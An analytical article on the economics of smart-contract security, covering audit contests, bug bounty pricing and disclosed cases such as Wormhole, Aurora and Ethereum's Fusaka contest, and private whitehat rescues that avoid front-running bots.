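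The formula can't be used when a contest finds nothing serious, so the owner has to guess how good the search was. Suppose the hypothetical team thinks there is a 30% chance that its code contains a critical bug, and that a contest would catch such a bug 80% of the time. After an empty contest, the chance of a critical bug falls to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%. If the contest would catch it only 40% of the time, the chance is still about 20%, which is alarming for a protocol about to hold $50 million. An empty contest should therefore reassure the owner only as far as they have reason to think that capable people searched the code.

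### Code that nobody had to read

Those grounds may be weak. In *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions*, written for Runtime Verification, Len (2024) points out that contest researchers earn most by hunting for the severe bugs they specialise in and then moving on to the next project. They may skim or skip code that seems unlikely to hide a rare, severe bug. At the time, the five main platforms were running ten contests between them. Four recent contests, which ran simultaneously on one platform for two or three weeks, averaged 5,342 lines of code each. The best researchers can't study ten projects properly in that time, so some contests may attract only beginners.

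Runtime Verification sells audits, but the incentive is real, and Consensys Diligence also says a major downside of contests is that nothing guarantees skilled people will look. Immunefi gives a partial answer in *Audit Competitions*, a sales page. It says the few people on an audit can read only so much in the time they have, while a contest's crowd includes specialists whom a firm might not employ and dozens of autonomous AI systems that don't get bored. Immunefi mentions recent contests with 952, 943 and 1,415 submissions.

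The number of submissions is weak evidence of how much of the code was reviewed, since 1,415 reports could all concern the same few functions. The point about AI systems is better, because they can read a dull file with almost no effort. The scoring formula also helps by paying far more for a bug that nobody else found, but it attracts people to neglected code only where they expect a bug worth reporting. The best reply may be that people obliged to read code can still miss its bugs. zkSync's auditors were under contract, and the later contest still found serious bugs.

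An owner can partly check coverage. Every report, even an invalid one, names some code, and so do most of the questions that researchers ask the developers. If the hypothetical team sorts these by file and finds that nobody mentioned the contract that sells off the collateral of borrowers who can't repay, it should pay somebody to read that contract before launch. The check isn't conclusive, because people can read a file carefully and have nothing to say about it. But it takes little extra work, since the team has to sort through the invalid reports anyway.

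### Contests compared with private audits

Immunefi has also tried to measure whether contests or audits find more bugs. It counted the critical and high-severity bugs in 58 of its own finished contests and in 1,178 published audit reports from Trail of Bits, Zellic and OpenZeppelin.

| | Immunefi contests | Private audits |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements counted | 58 | 1,178 |
| Serious bugs, average | 6.2 | 1.5 |
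| Serious bugs, median | 2 | 0 |
| Share that found a critical bug | more than 1 in 2 | 1 in 6 |
| Most serious bugs in one engagement | 43 | 21 |
| Cost per serious bug | $6,548 | about $66,000 |

The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026) repeated the main figures in August, attributing them to Immunefi, which sells contests and chose both what to count and what to compare it with. The gap is still large enough to be worth investigating.

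A few contests raise the average a lot. The contest that found 43 bugs accounts for 12% of the 361 total, and without it the average drops to about 5.6. The median of 2 is a better guide to what an ordinary client should expect, and 29% of the contests found nothing serious.

The two columns also describe different code, and Immunefi does not adjust for the amount of code in each engagement. If contests tend to cover whole systems while many of the audits covered a single contract or a small update, contests would find more bugs even with reviewers who were no better. Serious bugs per thousand lines would be a fairer measure.

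Severity ratings are also hard to compare, because each firm and platform has its own scale. By API Evangelist's totals, Code4rena's contests averaged about 3.1 high-severity bugs, roughly half of Immunefi's figure, even though Code4rena's "high" included everything that other platforms call critical. The code, the grading or both may have differed. If results from two contest platforms can differ by a factor of two, differences in scale could easily explain some of the fourfold gap between contests and audits.

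Allowing for the stage of review would probably make contests look better. Teams often hire a firm first and hold a contest afterwards, as Immunefi recommends, so contest researchers often search code from which auditors have already removed the easy bugs. Immunefi's example is Flare, whose FAssets code had been through repeated audits since 2022. One review, a month before the contest, covered the Core Vault component and found no high-severity bugs. In May 2025, 151 researchers competing for a $125,000 pool filed 633 reports over four weeks and found nine distinct high-severity bugs that could have lost users' funds. This is better evidence than the averages, since the contest searched code that auditors had already passed. But the last review covered only part of the code, and Immunefi sells contests, so it had reason to choose its best case.

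Immunefi doesn't know what the audits cost, so it assumes $100,000 each. For contests, it counts only the rewards paid to researchers, not its own fee. The assumption about audits would have to be very wrong to reverse the result, though. At 1.5 serious bugs per audit, an audit would have to cost less than $10,000 to match the contests' $6,548 per bug.

Contests probably find more serious bugs per dollar in code that is ready for a contest, though perhaps not ten times as many. To find out, someone would have to give the same finished code to an audit firm and a contest at the same time, hide each group's results from the other, and have one judge grade everything. It would also help to count the bugs that both groups missed and an attacker or bounty hunter later found. An audit may also improve a design in ways that a bug count doesn't measure, and Immunefi recommends firms for that work.

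### A $2 million contest for Ethereum

In 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, put an upgrade called Fusaka through a contest on Sherlock. The upgrade changed the software that runs the whole network, so a bad enough bug could have affected everything built on it. Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025) announced a four-week contest starting on 15 September, with Gnosis contributing $100,000 of the money and Lido $25,000. Both organisations depend on Ethereum.

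The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* set the prize pool by the severity of the worst bug found, at $50,000 for low, $200,000 for medium, $500,000 for high and the full $2 million for critical. Reports earned double points in the first week and one and a half times the points in the second, to give the developers more time to fix the bugs.

More than 510 people took part, according to Sherlock. They found no critical bugs, 4 of high severity, 2 medium and 8 low, plus 85 informational points, which unlocked $500,000. The winner, Alexfilippov314, found more than one of the high-severity bugs and took $151,669, about 30% of the money. That is a large share for one participant among so many, though smaller than xuwinnie's 46%.

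The owner paid about $125,000 for each high-severity bug, roughly nineteen times Immunefi's average for a serious bug. This doesn't make the contest a bad deal, because extensive internal review had already removed the easy bugs and "high" meant something much worse than usual. To qualify, a bug had to let an attacker do something like crash more than 33% of the network with a single message. Ethereum runs on several independently written programs, called clients, and a bug's grade depended on how widely its client was used. A bug that crashed only Lighthouse, which had 42% of its layer of the network, could be high. The same bug would normally be medium in Prysm, which had 31%, and low in Lodestar, which had 1%.

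Chao's formula would overestimate the number of bugs if applied to these results. The developers repaired each confirmed bug in public during the contest, and later reports of it earned nothing. A bug reported on the second day might have had a single reporter only because nobody else had time to find it.

The absence of critical bugs is more informative. Finding one would have quadrupled the pool, so the researchers had a strong reason to look, and over 500 did. This makes it much less likely that the code they saw contained a critical bug that a skilled outsider could find in four weeks.

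The code in the contest was not quite the code that ran. Fusaka went live on 3 December 2025, and the next day nearly all computers running the Prysm client ran out of resources. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* explains that validators, the computers that vote on new blocks, sent votes that referred to an old block. To check them, Prysm rebuilt old states of the whole ledger, sometimes more than 700 times at once. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, participation fell to 75%, and validators missed out on about 382 ether in rewards. Users noticed little because other clients kept working.

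The faulty change had reached Ethereum's test networks about a month earlier, so it apparently entered the code after the contest closed on 13 October. If so, contestants couldn't have found the bug. An owner who changes code after a contest needs those changes reviewed too, and the hypothetical lending team should set aside some of its money for that.

It is hard to tell what share of the bugs in the code the contest found. Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists dozens of bugs across eleven clients from September 2024 to December 2025, but it doesn't mark which ones the contest found or which were already in the code at the time. Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Client Bugs post mainnet* adds an outdated component in block-building software, found after the launch. Given when each bug was introduced and who found it, the Foundation could calculate what share of the discoverable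 bugs its $500,000 had bought. Even then, the Prysm failure would be hard to score. It appeared only when the network was large and many validators were out of sync, and Prysm's developers had seen a very similar failure in May 2023.

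## Pricing and running a bug bounty on live code

Like the Prysm client, most live protocols keep changing after their contests end. The hypothetical lending protocol may therefore contain faults even after a good contest. It now holds $50 million, and anyone who finds a fault can exploit it immediately. A bug bounty gives the finder a reason to report the fault instead. Unlike a contest, a bounty has no deadline or shared prize pool. The team usually pays only the first person to report a fault, so a bounty may cost nothing for two years and then a million dollars in a day.

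### Writing the terms

The team starts by listing the contracts to examine and the kinds of harm it will pay for. Immunefi publishes a standard scale that grades a fault by its effect. For smart contracts, stealing or permanently freezing users' funds is critical, and so is making the protocol insolvent. Temporarily freezing funds is high, disruption that earns the attacker nothing is medium, and failing to deliver promised returns without losing value is low. A fault that stopped all withdrawals for a day would be high on this scale, though Code4rena would probably have called it medium.

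Immunefi recommends excluding attacks that rely on leaked keys, administrator privileges or deceiving staff. This is sensible, because paying for successful phishing would encourage strangers to deceive a team's employees. But the exclusion also means a standard bounty offers little protection against thefts like the one at Bybit.

Researchers are not allowed to test attacks on the live contracts, because a test could lose users' money or reveal the flaw to a thief watching the network. Instead, they copy the blockchain's current state to their own computers, attack the copy, and submit a proof of concept.

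A team might fix a reported fault and then claim that it already knew about it. To earn the Immunefi Standard badge, a team has to record known faults in advance, either publicly or as reports to its own programme. Immunefi expects the team to pay the full reward for any reported fault it hadn't recorded.

The terms should also set deadlines. Injective, a blockchain built for trading, promises to acknowledge critical reports within 48 hours, resolve them within 30 days of escalation, and pay within 15 days of an invoice, according to Cantina's *Injective* (2026). Many programmes also check identity before they pay. Wormhole, which passes messages and assets between blockchains, asks for a passport and proof of address. Identity checks make the reward less attractive to people who want to stay anonymous, probably including many who are tempted to steal.

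The researcher usually has to reveal the fault before getting paid, which leaves them little to bargain with. Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025) describes Immunefi's remedy. Immunefi first tries to mediate, but it can only recommend a payment. If the programme has agreed to arbitration, either side can then take the dispute to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation. An arbitrator considers the report, the evidence and the programme's rules, and makes a binding decision that courts in 172 countries can enforce.

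Clifford Chance (2025) counted only 41 programmes that had signed up for arbitration by February 2025, with about $43 million in bounties between them. The hypothetical team should probably sign up too, because arbitration has little downside for an honest team and researchers have more reason to trust a promise that a court will enforce.

### Ten per cent of the funds at risk

In its 2021 manifesto, Immunefi argued that a vulnerability's value depends on the money it exposes, however easy it was to find. It therefore proposed paying 10% of the funds at risk for a critical vulnerability. A thief could take all the funds, but would have to launder them, sell them at a falling price, and live with the fear of prison or revenge. A researcher who reports the vulnerability gets clean money and a reputation that may lead to jobs. Immunefi presented the 10% rate as an experiment, to adjust as results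 came in.

The most obvious objection to a bounty of 10% of the funds at risk is the price, which would be $100 million for a contract holding $1 billion. Immunefi replied that losing the whole billion would be much worse, and that a team can advertise rewards of "up to" 10% and pay 1% where that seems fair. The first point is good, but the second weakens the proposal, because someone deciding whether to steal the funds or report the fault has to guess how much the team will pay once it knows the fault.

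Most teams also don't have funds of their own equal to 10% of their users' deposits. The hypothetical team can't pay $5 million from a $400,000 security budget. Immunefi suggested issuing new tokens, spreading the payment over time, adding a fee to build up a reserve, or asking users to approve in advance a payment from the protocol's funds.

Critics also worried that auditors would hide faults to claim bounties later, or that developers would plant them. Immunefi answered that dishonest insiders can already steal, so a bounty hardly adds to the risk, and that several independent reviews protect against both. The claim that bounties add little risk conflicts with the rest of Immunefi's case, because if a legal reward can tempt a thief to report a fault, it can also tempt a developer who would never dare to steal to plant one. Injective bars current and former employees, and anyone who worked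 on the affected code, from claiming rewards. That helps, though a developer could still pass the fault to a friend.

Immunefi doubted that bounties would draw auditors away from audits, because bounty hunters earn nothing unless they find a bug. It accepted a comparison with marine salvage, in which the law rewards volunteers who save a ship in danger.

Scaled rewards can also give finders a reason to delay their reports. If a protocol's holdings grow from $10 million today to $50 million next year, a finder who waits can earn $5 million instead of $1 million, provided nobody else reports the fault first. To encourage early reports, the Immunefi Standard requires programmes with scaled rewards to pay at least $50,000 for a critical fault, or 25% of the maximum if that is lower.

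### Would a thief take the money?

Consider a finder who cares only about money. Let V be the funds at risk and b the share of them that the team pays as a bounty. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch a thief, k the share of the money that a successful thief keeps after laundering and other costs, and L the penalty for a thief who fails, expressed in money. If a caught thief keeps nothing, reporting pays better when

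bV > (1 − p)kV − pL

For the hypothetical lending protocol, V is $50 million. Suppose a successful thief keeps half, the chance of capture is 30%, and the penalty is equivalent to losing $10 million. The expected value of the theft is 0.7 × $25 million − 0.3 × $10 million, or $14.5 million. A 10% bounty pays only $5 million, so this finder would steal.

The bounty would have to be 29% to match the theft. Alternatively, 10% would be enough if one of the other numbers changed:

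- a 57% chance of capture instead of 30%
- a thief who keeps 23% of the money instead of 50%
- a penalty worth about $42 million instead of $10 million

Nobody knows the true values, and the decision depends on the thief's own guesses. But the penalty doesn't grow in proportion to the theft, so a 10% bounty works worst where the most money is at stake. With the original numbers, the bounty changes this finder's mind only for thefts between about $8.6 million and $12 million. Below that range, theft isn't worthwhile even without a bounty, and above it the bounty is too small.

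Few people care only about money, though. Suppose a finder would steal only if it brought at least $12 million more than behaving honestly. Without a bounty, the finder would steal the $14.5 million. With a 10% bounty, stealing brings only $9.5 million more than reporting, so the finder reports. The bounty can therefore prevent some thefts, even though someone who cared only about money would still steal.

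Most programmes also cap the reward. If the hypothetical team caps it at $1 million, the maximum reward is 2% of current deposits, and would be only 0.2% if deposits grew to $500 million. A cap is reasonable for a team that can't pay more, but it removes most of the bounty's ability to compete with theft.

It may be cheaper to reduce what a thief can take. Wormhole limits how much value can leave a blockchain over a given period, and caps some rewards at 10% of what an attacker could extract in 24 hours. If the hypothetical protocol limited withdrawals to $5 million a day, and the team could stop an attack within a day, a thief could expect to lose $1.25 million on the same assumptions, even without a bounty. Users would sometimes have to wait for their money.

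### Paying honest people to search

A bounty can also give honest people a reason to look for faults, and a capped reward may be large enough to do this. A researcher who could earn $15,000 a month elsewhere needs a 1.5% chance each month of winning a $1 million reward to earn as much on average, which is about a one-in-six chance over a year.

Good code may not offer such odds. In the earlier example, a contest that found nothing still left an 8% chance that the protocol contained a critical bug. A $1 million reward for that bug is worth an average of $80,000 to all the searchers combined, which pays for just over five months of one person's time. A $5 million reward would pay for about 27 months. The chance of a bug rises whenever the team adds new code, so researchers may do best by checking updates.

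This may explain why some of the most heavily reviewed protocols offer the largest rewards. In November 2024 the exchange protocol Uniswap offered up to $15.5 million for faults in its new version, to beat a $15 million offer from LayerZero. Fortune (2024) reported that the new version had already been through nine audits and a $2.35 million contest in which 500 people found nothing severe. With a $15.5 million reward, a researcher needs only about a 0.1% chance of success each month for the search to be worthwhile.

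A researcher's expected reward from a bug bounty depends on the chance of being the first to report a fault. A researcher known as nnez found two critical faults in Aurora, a network that runs Ethereum programs on the NEAR blockchain, but others had reported the same faults four and six days earlier. Aurora Labs' *Bug Bounty Program / Reports and Rewards* (2022) records that nnez received a goodwill payment of $50,000 and might have earned $2 million by reporting two weeks sooner.

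### Hydra and the price of keeping quiet

*Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to make most bugs useless to a thief but still worth reporting. Several people write the same contract independently, preferably in different programming languages, and each version is called a head. A coordinating contract holds the money and sends every call to all the heads. If their results match, it carries out the call. If the results differ, at least one head must be wrong, so the coordinating contract cancels the call, pays the caller a bounty and switches to an emergency mode in which owners can recover their funds.

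A thief therefore needs a bug that makes every head give the same wrong answer. The paper measures this advantage with the exploit gap, which is the chance that an input breaks at least one head divided by the chance that it breaks the whole contract. If the gap is 100, only one in a hundred inputs that break a head can be used for theft.

Someone who has found a bug in one head can claim the bounty now or keep quiet and look for a bug that affects them all. Let α be the speed at which honest researchers search compared with this person. If bugs turn up at random times, the chance of finding a full exploit before an honest researcher claims the bounty is 1 / (α × gap + 1). Reporting pays better when

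bounty > funds held / (α × gap + 1)

Breidenbach and colleagues estimated an average gap of 4,400 for three heads from an older NASA experiment with independently written programs. With that gap and equal search speeds, a bounty of about $11,400 would be enough to protect the hypothetical protocol's $50 million. With a gap of 100, the bounty would have to be about $495,000, still far below the $14.5 million value of the theft.

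A simple version of the scheme fails on a public blockchain. A thief can keep a bug secret without giving up the bounty, by watching for an honest researcher's claim and front-running it. To prevent this, the researcher first sends a deposit to a new address that looks unrelated to the contract, and only later reveals that the payment was a claim. A thief who can't see claims being made has to keep making deposits to be sure of claiming first. In the paper's example, with a $100,000 bounty and a week of competition, a $278 deposit makes this unprofitable.

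The team put a token with three heads on Ethereum with a $3,000 bounty. While writing the heads, they found several bugs in each, but none that affected all three. They judged that the method would probably have prevented six of nine well-known contract failures, including the DAO theft, but would have only partly helped with the two largest, both in the Parity wallet.

The main weakness is that programmers often make the same mistakes. If the specification is wrong, all the heads may do the same wrong thing, and a thief still earns more by exploiting a bug that affects every head than by claiming the bounty. The gap of 4,400 also comes from a different kind of software, and the paper did not measure it for smart contracts. The emergency mode has no second version to check it. A mistake in one head can shut down the protocol, which may be very expensive for users of a lending market.

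Hydra also costs more to build and run. In the 2018 version, every call carried extra fees, and contracts that store a lot of data cost nearly three times as much to run with three heads. Writing 4,000 lines three times could easily use up the hypothetical team's whole budget. The 2018 version supported 76% of the contracts then in use on Ethereum, but not the instruction that upgradeable proxies use to run another contract's code. The method seems best suited to a small contract that holds a lot of money and rarely changes.

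### Wormhole and Aurora

Wormhole opened its bug bounty in February 2022, shortly after losing about $323 million to a thief. On 24 February, 13 days after the bounty opened, a researcher known as satya0x reported another critical fault. Wormhole's code was divided into a proxy and a logic contract. According to Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review*, an earlier fix had left the logic contract without its initial settings, so anyone could call its setup function and name themselves as its guardian.

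The new guardian could then order an upgrade to a malicious contract containing a self-destruct instruction. The logic contract would run that instruction as if it were its own and erase itself. The proxy would then forward calls to an empty address, and nobody could repair it, because the upgrade function was in the erased code. The contract held $736 million at the time. The Wormhole team fixed the fault the same day by calling the setup function themselves, and paid satya0x $10 million.

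An attacker could have locked up this money but not taken it. Even a tiny bounty would therefore have paid the finder more than an attack, unless the finder had planned to blackmail Wormhole or bet against its token. The $10 million made much more sense as an advertisement to other researchers.

Two months later, Aurora faced a fault that a thief could have exploited directly. To withdraw ether from Aurora, a user sent it to a built-in exit contract, which recorded the payment so that the system would release the same amount on NEAR. According to Immunefi's *Aurora Inflation Spend Bugfix Review*, an attacker could write a contract that ran the exit contract's code itself instead of sending ether to it. The payment would still be recorded, but the attacker would keep the ether. An attacker who started with 1 ether would then have 1 on Aurora and 1 on NEAR. Moving the NEAR ether back to Aurora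 would give the attacker 2 there, and repeating the process would give 4, then 8. Seventeen rounds would have turned 1 ether into more than the roughly 70,000 that the bridge held.

That ether was worth about $204 million. A researcher known as pwning.eth reported the fault on 26 April 2022, the same month Aurora opened its bounty, and received the maximum reward of $6 million. Aurora Labs admits in *Aurora Mitigates Its Inflation Vulnerability* that it should have caught the fault earlier. Under the assumptions used for the lending protocol, stealing the ether would have been worth about $68 million. So pwning.eth either thought theft was much riskier than those assumptions imply or, more likely, didn't want to steal.

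Even these famous rewards were well below 10%. The table also includes a second Aurora fault and a payment by the trading protocol Hydration that Bifrost (2025) mentioned when it launched its own bounty.

| Report | Funds at risk | Reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormhole, February 2022 | $736 million | $10 million | 1.4% |
| Aurora, April 2022 | $204 million | $6 million | 2.9% |
| Aurora, June 2022 | $62.9 million | $1 million | 1.6% |
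| Hydration, 2025 | over $22 million | $500,000 | under 2.3% |

The Aurora rewards were also worth less than they seemed. Aurora paid pwning.eth in 1.725 million of its own tokens, released evenly over a year. The token amounts in its ledger imply that the price fell from about $3.48 in May 2022 to $1.70 in July and $1.14 in late September, when nearly two thirds of the tokens were still to come. The dollar figure for a reward paid in tokens can therefore overstate what the researcher receives. The team also has to budget for the platform's fee. Aurora paid Immunefi a further $600,000, or 10% of the reward.

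### What five years of reports show

Immunefi studied confirmed and paid reports from 593 bounty programmes between January 2021 and February 2026. Among those open for at least a year, 61.4% had paid for a critical bug. The share was 87.2% at three years and 93.9% at five. The 364 programmes that had paid for a critical bug averaged 2.7 each, and 129 of them had paid for critical bugs in two or more calendar years. Immunefi concludes that finding a critical bug is only a matter of time.

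That is a fair warning to a team that thinks an audit has made its code safe, but the 93.9% should be read with caution. Immunefi launched in December 2020, so programmes five years old must have opened in its first few months. There may be few of them, since 31 out of 33 would give the same percentage. The figure also leaves out protocols that failed or closed their bounties. The survivors are likely to be larger and better known, and to attract more researchers.

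The projects also changed their code over those five years. A critical bug reported in 2025 may have been in code written in 2024, so the study doesn't show that 94% of contracts launched in 2021 contained a critical bug on the first day. Not every critical bug puts deposits at risk either, because Immunefi's scale also gives that grade to bugs that can take down a protocol's website.

The median payment for a critical bug was $20,000 and the mean was $114,355. The Wormhole and Aurora rewards alone make up about 15% of the $107.3 million paid for critical bugs. If $20,000 were 10% of the funds at risk, a typical critical bug would have threatened only $200,000. So either most critical bugs threaten fairly little money or most programmes pay much less than 10%. The large cases suggest that underpayment is at least part of the explanation. To replace a $15,000 monthly income with median rewards,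 a researcher would need a 75% chance of finding a critical bug each month.

The median hack in 2024 and 2025 took $2.2 million, 110 times the median bounty reward of $20,000, which supports offering a bounty. Immunefi, which sells bounties, compares the same reward with a loss of about $25 million from a hack. That comparison is less fair because $25 million is close to the mean, which a few enormous thefts push up.

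It is harder to know how many of the reports prevented a theft. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) points out that the number and severity of reports can't measure a programme's value, because the owner's staff would have found some of the bugs before an attacker did. nnez's duplicates are useful evidence because when two people independently find the same fault within a week, a thief could probably have found it soon as well. The evidence would be weaker if Aurora's repair had revealed the fault.

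Immunefi estimates that researchers have reported about 1,238 critical bugs through bounties, while attackers have exploited about 320 faults in code. These counts don't measure the share of attacks that bounties stop, because the 320 include faults in protocols that had no bounty. The exploited faults also cost about $21 million each on average, so they may have been far more dangerous than the typical reported bug.

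Lido, a service that pools ether and earns rewards by helping to run Ethereum, is a more ordinary case than Wormhole. Its bounty has been open since May 2021 and offers up to $2 million. By 19 August 2026 it had paid a little over $395,000 for 43 reports, according to Lido's *Bug Bounty Program with Immunefi* (2026), an average of about $9,200 a report and $75,000 a year. The hypothetical team could cover a few years of payouts at that rate from its security budget, but it would need a separate plan for paying the maximum.

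### Losses outside the code

Crypto projects lost about $972 million in the first half of 2026, less than half of what they lost in the first half of 2025. The losses came from 207 incidents, the most Immunefi has recorded in a half-year. Researchers on Immunefi's platform earned about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs over the same period, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). In July, The Block reported another $110 million in losses and $2.32 million in payments to researchers.

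Bounties could not have prevented all of these losses. Immunefi found that the worst damage increasingly comes from stolen keys, misused privileges, badly configured links between blockchains and other infrastructure failures. Thieves took $3.4 billion across crypto in 2025, of which Immunefi attributes only about $790 million to faults in code. Even that may be too high, because Immunefi calculated it by subtracting only the largest wallet and exchange thefts from the total.

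The shift away from attacks on code is clearest when the count includes exchanges and personal wallets. Losses for DeFi protocols alone fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, then rose to $680.3 million in 2025. Infrastructure attacks, such as those using leaked keys, fell from 30.7% of DeFi losses in 2022 to 10.3% in 2025, according to Immunefi figures that ChainCatcher reported. A lending protocol should protect its keys, but at least until 2025 it still had good reason to worry about its code.

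### Refused payments, smaller rewards and deposits

In 2026 a researcher known as al_f4lc0n accused Injective of failing to pay for the report of a fault that let anyone drain any account on its blockchain. According to Protos' *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure*, an attacker could create a worthless token and place orders from other people's accounts to buy it at any price. The researcher says that this put more than $500 million at risk, and that Injective fixed the fault, went silent for three months, and then offered $50,000 but did not pay it.

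Injective did not answer Protos before publication, so this account comes only from the researcher. Immunefi's *Injective* (2025) lists a reward of "up to" $500,000 for critical faults, which didn't oblige Injective to pay the maximum. But $50,000 would be 0.01% of the funds that the researcher says were at risk. If other researchers come to expect rewards that small, the $500,000 maximum will do little to attract them.

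Injective's current terms, on Cantina since June 2026, keep the $500,000 maximum but reserve it for faults that damage the whole blockchain so badly that its operators must halt it or rewrite its history. A substantial loss of users' funds within one part of the system is rated high, which pays at most $50,000. Injective has promised to answer reports quickly, but it has sole discretion over rewards and guarantees no particular amount.

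Wormhole has cut its rewards too. An earlier version of its terms offered up to 20 million of its own tokens. Immunefi's *Wormhole* (2022), a page last updated in November 2026, sets the maximum at $1 million, paid in tokens that the researcher can't sell immediately. For a fault that permanently locks up funds, like the one that earned satya0x $10 million, the limit is now $250,000 or 1% of the value, whichever is lower.

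THORChain, a protocol for trading between blockchains, dropped its bounty. It had offered up to $500,000 on Immunefi since 2021. In November 2024 the researcher Luke Parker accused THORChain of leaving the platform after Immunefi ruled that the protocol owed him about $270,000. The Defiant reports that THORChain then ran its own programme, which researchers say it ended in March 2026, two months before attackers exploited the protocol. There is no evidence that a bounty would have prevented the attack, but anyone who found a fault in those two months had less reason to report it.

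Some programmes now require researchers to pay a deposit with each report, such as Injective's $50. If the hypothetical team returned deposits only for valid reports, somebody sending 500 guesses would risk $25,000, while a careful researcher would risk very little. A deposit doesn't always keep the number of reports low, since Injective's page lists 804 submissions.

A deposit also makes a careless rejection more costly for the researcher. In *Rejected as Invalid. Publicized as Critical. Reported as Fixed*, a complaint on the forum of Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, a researcher describes paying 50 USDC (about $50) to submit a report that the reviewers closed after 16 minutes without a refund. The researcher says the reviewers had rejected another report by claiming that code it cited did not exist, then described that same code in their reply to the next report. A team that charges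 for reports should at least give a specific reason for each rejection and return the money when its reviewers get the facts wrong.

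## Rescuing funds during an attack

A bug bounty helps only if the team can fix the fault in time. If an attacker is already exploiting it, or nobody can change the contract, a whitehat rescue may be the only way to save the money, but front-running makes the rescue risky.

### From sender to block

Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. After signing a transaction, a user's wallet can broadcast it to the network's computers. They pass it to one another and keep it in the mempool, a pool of waiting transactions that anyone can read.

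*Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025) describes how a transaction then reaches the blockchain. For each block, one participant, called the proposer, has the right to add it to the blockchain. In more than 95% of cases, the proposer leaves the choice of transactions to specialists called builders. Each builder chooses and orders transactions, then offers the proposer a payment for using the resulting block. A relay passes on the highest offer. Builders earn fees from the transactions they include, so a sender who wants their transaction to go first offers a higher fee. Before September 2022, miners chose the transactions and added the blocks themselves, usually putting the transactions with the highest fees first.

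Suppose a whitehat discovers that anyone can withdraw all $50 million from the hypothetical lending protocol, and sends a public transaction that moves the money to a safe address. Bots run every waiting transaction on their own copy of the blockchain to see whether it makes a profit. One of them replaces the whitehat's address with its owner's, checks that the altered transaction still works, and sends it with a higher fee. The bot's owner doesn't need to understand the fault or know about the protocol.

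The whitehat could offer a higher fee too, but the bots can keep bidding until almost all the money goes to fees. In *BACKRUNNER*, Shou, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested this on BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain. They put $3,000 into a deliberately vulnerable contract and attacked it with a public transaction. At least six bots made 189 bids in under 600 milliseconds, and the price offered per unit of computation rose 6,000-fold. Fees took about 80% of the $3,000.

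A sender can avoid this auction by keeping the transaction out of the mempool and sending it to builders directly or through a service. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people profit from transaction ordering, quotes an estimate that private routes now account for 80% of use on Ethereum.

A private transaction waits until a builder who has received it wins a block. If those builders produce a share q of all blocks, and each block is an independent draw, the average wait is 1/q blocks. The chance of still waiting after k blocks is (1 − q)^k. According to Canidio and Pahari, the largest builder produces about half of all blocks and the top three produce more than 90%. A whitehat who trusts only the largest would wait 24 seconds on average, with about a 3% chance of still waiting after a minute. Sending the transaction to all three cuts that chance to about 1 in 100,000, but two more firms could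 then copy the rescue.

Private transactions sometimes become public. Canidio and Pahari studied 15,097 candidate blocks from eight minutes in December 2024. They found 12 user transactions that stayed with a single losing builder for two or three rounds and then appeared in the mempool. A bot attacked one of them. A private service probably stopped trying to submit them privately and sent them publicly, which would be disastrous for a rescue.

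Private transactions can also leak because the network occasionally discards a block after broadcasting it, which reveals the transactions inside. Over three years, bots attacked 2,875 transactions that had probably leaked this way, according to *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026). The paper traces further attacks to auctions in which some private services sell bots information about users' trades. A rescuer should therefore use a service that neither shares transactions with bidders nor falls back on the mempool.

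Some networks have no public mempool. On Base and Arbitrum, a single operator receives and orders the transactions. The lack of a public mempool makes it harder to copy a rescue transaction, but also harder for a whitehat to spot a theft before it happens.

### A rescue before any theft

In 2020 the researcher samczsun came across a contract holding about 25,000 ether, worth $9.6 million. Anyone could create its tokens for free and exchange them for the ether. samczsun's *Escaping the Dark Forest* describes the next seven hours, with contributions from others who took part.

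samczsun confirmed the fault by writing an exploit and running it on a private machine. The contract belonged to Lien Finance, whose team was anonymous. Asking in the project's public chat might have given the fault to a thief, so samczsun looked for the firms that had audited Lien. People at ConsenSys Diligence and CertiK helped to reach the team and verify its identity. The rescuers also checked helpers' identities by official email, and kept the details from people who didn't yet need them. An owner can save hours here by publishing a security contact that somebody answers at night.

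The next decision is how to protect the money. In an interview published by ChainCatcher, a whitehat suggests trying to stop the protocol or use its administrators' keys, and exploiting the fault only as a last resort. Pausing is usually better than exploiting the fault because nobody has to take custody of the funds. But if the hypothetical lending protocol paused everything, borrowers couldn't repay and the protocol couldn't sell their collateral, so a falling market might leave it with bad debts. The team should decide in advance which functions to pause, and practise pausing them.

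Lien's rescuers considered exploiting the fault with a public transaction, but bots might have copied it. They also considered telling users to withdraw, which would have alerted thieves. Lien's team agreed that both were too dangerous and gave permission for a private rescue.

The rescuers had good reason to fear bots. A few weeks earlier, *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020) had described an attempt to recover tokens accidentally sent to a Uniswap contract. Anyone could claim the tokens, and bots claimed them first. Scott Bigelow, who had worked on that attempt, also joined the Lien rescue.

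Sending transactions privately to miners was not yet a standard service. SparkPool, a group of miners, built one for the rescue in two hours and then fixed its bugs. Bigelow tested it with a harmless transaction, and the rescuers repeatedly simulated the real ones. They then waited about 15 blocks for SparkPool to mine one, because no other miner had the transactions.

The rescuers' four transactions created 30,000 tokens and sent them to Lien's team, which exchanged them for the ether in a separate transaction, so the rescuers never held the ether. This made the attack harder to copy, and it spared Bigelow from briefly receiving $9.6 million of income. If rescuers have to hold the money, they should use a wallet that requires several people's signatures and tell the owners its address immediately. Returning the money may take much longer than the rescue, because someone has to work out what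 each depositor owned before the attack.

The rescue depended on the right people being awake and willing to help. A team can't arrange that, but it can keep a list of contacts, test its pause function, set up a way to send transactions privately to block builders, and agree beforehand on who may act and how much they will be paid.

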